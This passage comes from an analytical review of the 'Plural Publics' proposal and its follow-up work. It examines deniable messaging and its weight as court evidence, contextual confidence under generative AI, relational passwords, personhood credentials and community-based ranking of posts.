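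These figures are weaker evidence against deniability than they seem. Judges have little reason to consider forgery when nobody alleges it, and some of the people who do allege it are probably lying. Leiken and Park also argue that the courts are right to admit these chats. Courts already hear witnesses who may be lying and admit letters that may be fake, and they let a jury or judge decide what to believe. The same applies to a deniable chat, which lacks one possible proof of authorship, so the court has to consider whether the witness is honest and whether other evidence supports the testimony.

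Leiken and Park suggest thinking about "credibility" instead. Whether people believe a leak depends on how good a forgery must be to pass in that setting, how easily someone could make one that good, and how long the system keeps messages by default. The same forgery might fool a few friends but not national newspapers that examined it. Cryptographic deniability affects only the ease of forgery, and only partly, because a forger also needs a usable tool.

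It is still unclear whether easily made fakes have since made people more suspicious. Reitinger and colleagues ran their surveys before AI image generators were in wide use, so their results cannot settle a prediction about a world full of convincing fakes. More recently, Leiken and Park repeated Yadav's searches to find later US cases, and found that judges were still admitting the chats as evidence. But they studied only what judges admit, and juries or the public may have become more sceptical.

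### Secrets that outsiders can check

Deniability does not protect information that people can easily test for themselves. Plurality gives the example of a community password. Someone who receives a leaked password can try it without knowing who sent it. The location of buried treasure is better protected, because checking it means going there and digging.

Goldberg's leak was easy to check. He at first suspected that the Signal group was a hoax, but became convinced it was real when reports of explosions in Yemen matched the time given in the chat. Before he published his story, a spokesman for the National Security Council told him that the messages appeared to be authentic. Officials later disputed whether the messages were classified or amounted to war plans, but not whether they had written them. Signal's deniability did not help them, because the explosions and the spokesman's statement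 had already confirmed the leak.

Deniability therefore suits opinions, jokes and admissions better than plans, passwords or addresses. It also does little to stop AI developers from training on a group's messages, because a model can learn from text without proof of who wrote it. Jain and colleagues hope a combination of their tools would prevent such training, which would require keeping the text away from developers.

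### Combining the tools

Jain and colleagues sketch a combined design in which two people would use identity certificates to prove privately, through a ledger, that they share some earlier context, such as a secret. Each could then be confident that the other held the right certificates. They would exchange deniable messages, so neither could prove to outsiders what the other had said. The design would be a good defence against a scammer with a cloned voice, who would lack both the certificate and the secret.

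Plurality extends the idea to a whole community, whose members would keep a shared ledger built from designated verifier proofs. The entries would be common knowledge inside the group, but a member who leaked them could not prove to outsiders that they were genuine.

Parts of these designs can conflict, however. A ledger is a lasting record, which disappearing messages are meant to avoid. Posting a proof from the sender's own account would also identify the signer and defeat the scheme, so Bottazzi and Jain have an intermediary account post every proof. The date of an entry could be revealing too. Suppose Alice and Bob fall out in June over an entry posted in March. Bob would have had to forge it three months before he had a motive, so outsiders who could see the date would have a reason to think it genuine, even though the signature proved nothing to them.

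### Criminal use

Jain and colleagues acknowledge the risk of criminal use but propose no safeguard. Of the 35 students in the study by Rajendran and colleagues, 20 opposed deniable messaging, mainly because people could misuse it, while six favoured it and eight wanted some balance between deniability and accountability.

Deniability can also harm people who need to prove what someone told them, such as a tenant whose landlord promised repairs or a victim of threats. In the survey by Yadav and colleagues, 60% of respondents wanted only messages that the sender could not disown, and 13% wanted only deniable messages. The question came after several scenarios about verifying who had sent a message, which may have influenced the answers.

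So far, deniability seems to have given defendants little protection in court. Collins and colleagues argue that even if deniability worked fully in practice, judges could still convict people of serious crimes on other evidence. Encryption and disappearing messages hinder investigators more, because they can leave no readable messages to bring to court.

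## How plurality researchers took up the idea

Microsoft's Plural Technology Collaboratory, where Jain and Weyl both worked, was the first group to take up "Plural Publics". When Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl presented the paper in March 2023, they wrote that the Collaboratory would spend the coming months building integrated suites of tools for establishing and protecting context. They planned to draw on Microsoft's open-source research, including the U-Prove certificate system.

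*Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, by Weyl, Jain and colleagues, set out five areas of research, from verifying content and identity to distributed computing. The Collaboratory's partners included the Collective Intelligence Project, the accounting firm EY and Protocol Labs, a developer of decentralised data storage.

Most of what followed the paper was further theory, and Microsoft's own pages show no sign of the promised tools. In July 2026, Microsoft Research listed three articles by the group: the launch announcement, the post about "Plural Publics", and one about open-source projects that use git, a system for tracking changes to software. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page described three current projects, on religious communities, social media and civic engagement, and did not mention U-Prove. The tools may have come out elsewhere or under another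 name. Bottazzi and Jain's prototype for deniable signatures dates from 2022, too early to be one of the promised tools.

### Contextual confidence

In October 2023 Jain followed up "Plural Publics" with *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, written with Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows, and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. The three researchers say that people have "contextual confidence" when they can identify the true context of a communication and protect what they say from reuse outside that context.

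They also change the meaning of "context". "Plural Publics" uses the word for the background that a group knows in common, while they use it for the "who, why, where, when, and how" of an exchange, as distinct from its content. The new definition handles voice cloning better, because a scammer who imitates a relative has falsified the "who". But it leaves out much of the earlier concern with common knowledge. The ten tenants planning a rent strike could each know who posted the plan, when and why, and still not know whether the other nine had read it.

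Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin argue that identifying context and protecting it depend on each other. Members of a support group can agree to keep everything said in the room private, but the agreement does little good if they cannot tell who is in the room. Knowing who is there also helps less if anyone there can pass on a recording.

Their account of why shared context is harder to protect online also explains the appeal of deniable messages. If Zoë tells Pamela what Shrey said at a meeting, Pamela assumes that the wording has changed and may wonder whether Zoë has been fair. But if Zoë forwards Shrey's email, Pamela assumes it is exactly what he wrote. A deniable message would bring back some of the doubt people have about hearsay.

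Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin list 11 problems that generative AI creates or worsens, five of identification and six of protection. Some don't involve messages between people, the main subject of "Plural Publics". For example, someone connected with a drug company could replace a model that doctors trust with an imitation that recommends the company's drug. Māori speakers face problems of both identification and protection. OpenAI had trained its speech recognition tool, Whisper, on thousands of hours of their language, which worried Indigenous activists. Outsiders could use such models to pass as members of the culture, and the models reuse speech that people recorded for other purposes.

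### Containment and mobilization

Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin discuss 16 responses, which they divide into "containment" and "mobilization". Containment strategies are meant to reverse habits already established online. One is content provenance, in which everyone who creates or edits a file adds a signed entry to its history. This counters the habit of circulating pictures and text with no record of their origin. Mobilization strategies are meant to set good habits for new kinds of communication before bad ones form. Watermarking, for instance, hides a pattern in a model's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

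The division between mobilization and containment is hard to apply. The paper's summary table classes deniable messages as mobilization and the verification of training data as containment, while the text does the reverse. The paper also counts passwords against voice-cloning scams as mobilization, although it cites news reports of such scams from months earlier. The two categories describe when a response comes more than how it works, so they give a group little help in choosing between tools.

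### Relational passwords

A "relational password" is a word, phrase or call-and-answer routine that two people use to recognise each other. A parent who gets an urgent call in a child's voice could ask for the name of the child's third-grade teacher. Relational passwords need no new technology. They put into practice the prediction in the epigraph of "Plural Publics" that secrets will serve as Turing tests.

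A good password is hard to guess and easy to remember. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin think shared memories, such as the place where two friends met in the summer of 2002, meet both requirements. Close friends and relatives have many such memories, but colleagues in different organisations have fewer and find it harder to choose one that a hacker could not learn.

People also have to choose whether to agree on the password in advance. A fixed phrase is easy to use, but someone may steal it, especially if either person stores it on a device. Improvising a question avoids that risk, but a frightened parent may not think of a good one, and a child who is really in trouble may not remember the answer.

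The teacher's name is a doubtful example because it resembles the account-recovery questions about schools and maiden names that the authors want to improve on, and a scammer might find it in an old post or a school newsletter. A private joke that was never recorded would be safer. The method also protects only people who think to ask, and scammers rush their victims to keep them from thinking.

### A chief executive's AI double

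To show what their framework adds, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin imagine a chief executive who wants an AI model of herself. The model would answer employees' concerns, attend meetings in her place and gather information to advise her.

They compare three ways of reviewing the plan. A review that treats privacy as control over personal data would remove sensitive material from the model's training data and answers, perhaps including what made it useful. A review concerned with accuracy would keep checking whether the answers matched what the executive would have said, which could take up the time the model was meant to save. A review based on contextual confidence would make four recommendations:

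- Employees pass a comprehension test before using the model.
- The company regularly proves that the model is the genuine one.
- Every message from the model discloses that a model wrote it.
- Off-the-record conversations use designated verifier signatures.

The second recommendation is the hardest to carry out. The company could attach a short fingerprint to each answer, computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but employees would have to trust whoever reported it, since an impostor could copy it. A cryptographic proof that those weights produced the answer would remove the need for trust, but in 2023 such proofs were still slow for large models.

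The recommendations also leave out the risk that would probably worry employees most. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin note that nobody in this example knows how the company or the executive may use what employees tell the model. Designated verifier signatures would make it harder to prove to outsiders what an employee had said, but they would not stop the executive from reading a complaint and acting against the person who made it. A reviewer applying Nissenbaum's theory, on which the authors draw heavily, would start by asking whether that flow of information suited the relationship between employer and employee. The privacy review in the example uses a much narrower idea of privacy, which makes it easier for the authors' approach to look better by comparison.

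### Setting norms and enforcing them

Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin admit that their strategies mainly set norms and do little to enforce them. Someone who receives a deniable message can still photograph the screen with another phone. The authors hope that deniable messaging would lead people to see such a photograph as a breach of trust and to regard it with suspicion. The surveys of how people react to screenshots give limited support to the hope that people would be suspicious.

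Enforcement, they say, needs commitment and then accountability. On a video call, a recording notice makes everyone aware of the recording and the terms for using it, and staying on the call implies acceptance. This is close to creating common knowledge, although many people will not have read the terms. Accountability means that a person who breaks the commitment faces consequences. A court may treat misuse of the recording as a breach of contract, but for most conversations the platform or group would have to devise its own penalties. They say that few methods exist for either commitment or accountability.

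Many of the strategies also depend on central control. A company can limit how people use a model on its own servers, but it cannot easily do so once they have downloaded the model.

### A digital right of association

Weyl returned to the idea in *Plurality* (2024), which he wrote with Audrey Tang and a community of contributors. The chapter "Association and ⿻ Publics" (the symbol stands for "plural") presents protecting groups as part of a right to digital freedom of association.

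Plurality treats a group as more than a set of similar people. It defines a group's beliefs and goals as those its members hold in common, which may differ from what most of them privately think. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it only when a child's laughter shows them that the others see it too. Freedom of association is therefore partly the freedom to create common beliefs. It also requires some secrecy, because a group is no longer distinct once everybody shares its beliefs.

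The usual scale from private to public cannot describe this, so the chapter adds a second dimension, which runs from information that is widely available but hardly noticed to information that a specific group understands together. In the children's book *Where's Waldo?*, a man is in plain view, but readers struggle to find him in the crowd. About 100,000 people shared the secret of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both cases fall near the middle of the private–public scale but at opposite ends of the second dimension. Plural publics belong at the Manhattan Project's end.

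The contrast is useful because it separates two failures that "Plural Publics" tends to treat together. A plan buried among hundreds of messages in an open forum is hard to find, as Waldo is, and encrypting the forum would not help. The Manhattan Project is an imperfect example, though, because the US Army told most of the project's workers only what they needed for their own tasks. They shared a secret with little common understanding of it.

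*Plurality* also argues that privacy usually concerns groups. A person's genetic data reveals facts about relatives, and a message has at least two parties, so one person's disclosure can expose others who did not agree to it. This is a good reason to guard against over-sharing by members. But the chapter also gives #MeToo as an example of how common knowledge leads to action, because accusers who spoke publicly about sexual misconduct made others feel safe to do the same. Some accusers revealed what a workplace or profession had kept to itself. A right that let groups keep their secrets would need an exception for members whom the secrecy harms.

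The authors expect online groups to depend heavily on technical standards. They imagine existing standards for cryptography, blockchains and social networks converging on a widely accepted technical definition of an "association", which groups could use to form and preserve themselves. Such a standard could make association easier, but it would not stop a government from banning the software or arresting a group's members.

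A short story at the start of the chapter shows another limit. Faisal uses proof of citizenship and credentials from past programming events to join an online group defending a city's power grid, but he is working for the attackers. The group's safeguards keep him from getting a copy of its code that he can trust, but they don't keep him out, because his certificates are genuine.

### Personhood credentials

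*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much simpler kind of certificate, which shows a website that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Jain and Siddarth were among the paper's 32 authors, and Jain and Hitzig were two of its three corresponding authors. Most of the others came from outside the original group, including researchers at OpenAI, Oxford and MIT.

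A government or other trusted body would issue at most one credential to each person, after a check with an offline component, such as meeting the applicant. The holder would have a different pseudonym at every website. Neither the websites nor the issuer could link these pseudonyms, even by working together, so a forum could allow one account per credential and keep out someone it had banned without learning anyone's name.

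This would help an open forum more than a bounded public. It would make flooding the tenants' chat with automated accounts harder, but it would not keep out a stranger posing as a neighbour, who is also a real person. Separate pseudonyms would suit overlapping publics, since a nurse could join a staff forum and a union forum without revealing either account to members of the other forum. She would still need another certificate to show that she was a nurse.

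### Showing what communities share

Weyl and Siddarth moved further from the original proposal in *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), written with Tang and three researchers from King's College London, the University of Groningen and Vanderbilt University. The paper mainly addresses people's inability to tell which groups' views a post reflects. A user may think that everyone agrees with a viral post when only one narrow community does.

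Their proposed platform would identify communities from what users join, like and read, and ask users to consent to membership. It would then label each post with its "social provenance", such as whether it is popular with Americans or debated among them. A Republican might see that a post unites Republicans but divides the country.

The labels also affect ranking. In each community, a post's score is the interest in it multiplied by how well it unites the members or how clearly it represents one side of a dispute, whichever is greater. The platform adds up these scores for each user, giving more weight to communities the user cares about and those that have paid for influence. Another score reflects how the post fits the user's mix of communities.

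Suppose a nurse gives her hospital a weight of 0.6 and her union 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that personal score. Post A scores 0.8 in the hospital and 0.1 in the union, for a total of 0.52. Post B scores 0.3 and 0.7, for a total of 0.46. If these are the only posts, A gets 53% of her attention. If the union then pays to double its influence, the totals become 0.56 for A and 0.74 for B, and B gets 57%. Groups with money could therefore buy prominence. Weyl and colleagues suggest that platforms subsidise new communities until they can pay.

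This design addresses a problem that group chats leave unsolved. Members who care equally about a community would see a post with similar prominence and the same label, so each would have reason to think the others had seen it. Because the label describes a crowd, it could encourage people to join a protest that needs a tenth of a city. It would be less useful to the tenants, who need to know about nine particular neighbours.

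Weyl and colleagues make shielding groups an optional addition to their design, most of which assumes that the relevant data is public. For platforms where it is not, they suggest blocking reposts from one community to another and using designated verifier signatures. Communities could also lower the standing of members who repost improperly, which would make their future posts less prominent. "Contextual Confidence" lacked this kind of penalty, which works only if the community can identify who leaked.

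The change is in tension with the political argument of "Plural Publics". "Plural Publics" says that authoritarian regimes fear people coordinating out of the state's sight, and a platform that detects communities and looks for someone to represent each one would hold a record of such groups. Weyl and colleagues propose publishing only totals and letting members hide some affiliations, but in the version they describe most fully, users would still have to trust the platform with the underlying data. They also sketch a decentralised version in which communities would share only totals with each other.

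Weyl and colleagues call the design speculative and untested. They suggest that a news platform start by labelling posts for some users and measuring whether those users get better at judging what other groups think. By July 2026, Microsoft Research was developing a prototype with open-source collaborators, who were piloting it on several platforms, but the project page gave no results.

### Who cites the paper

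The later works cite "Plural Publics" only briefly. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin mention it in a footnote about threats to a plural society. Plurality lists it as further reading after "Contextual Confidence", and Weyl and colleagues cite it twice in discussions of context and privacy. The proposal for personhood credentials by Adler and colleagues cites "Contextual Confidence" but not "Plural Publics", even though Jain and Siddarth co-wrote the proposal and "Plural Publics". "Contextual Confidence", the successor to "Plural Publics", has become the more useful reference, perhaps because it offers a definition and a list of strategies that apply beyond group communication.

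Each of these four works shares at least one author with the original paper. They show that Jain, Siddarth and Weyl kept developing the idea and brought in collaborators such as Hitzig, Tang and Thorburn, but they are not independent support for it. They are also a poor measure of outside interest, since people can use an idea without citing it or arrive at it separately. For example, AT Protocol's spaces resemble the paper's publics, but that does not show that the developers got the idea from the paper.
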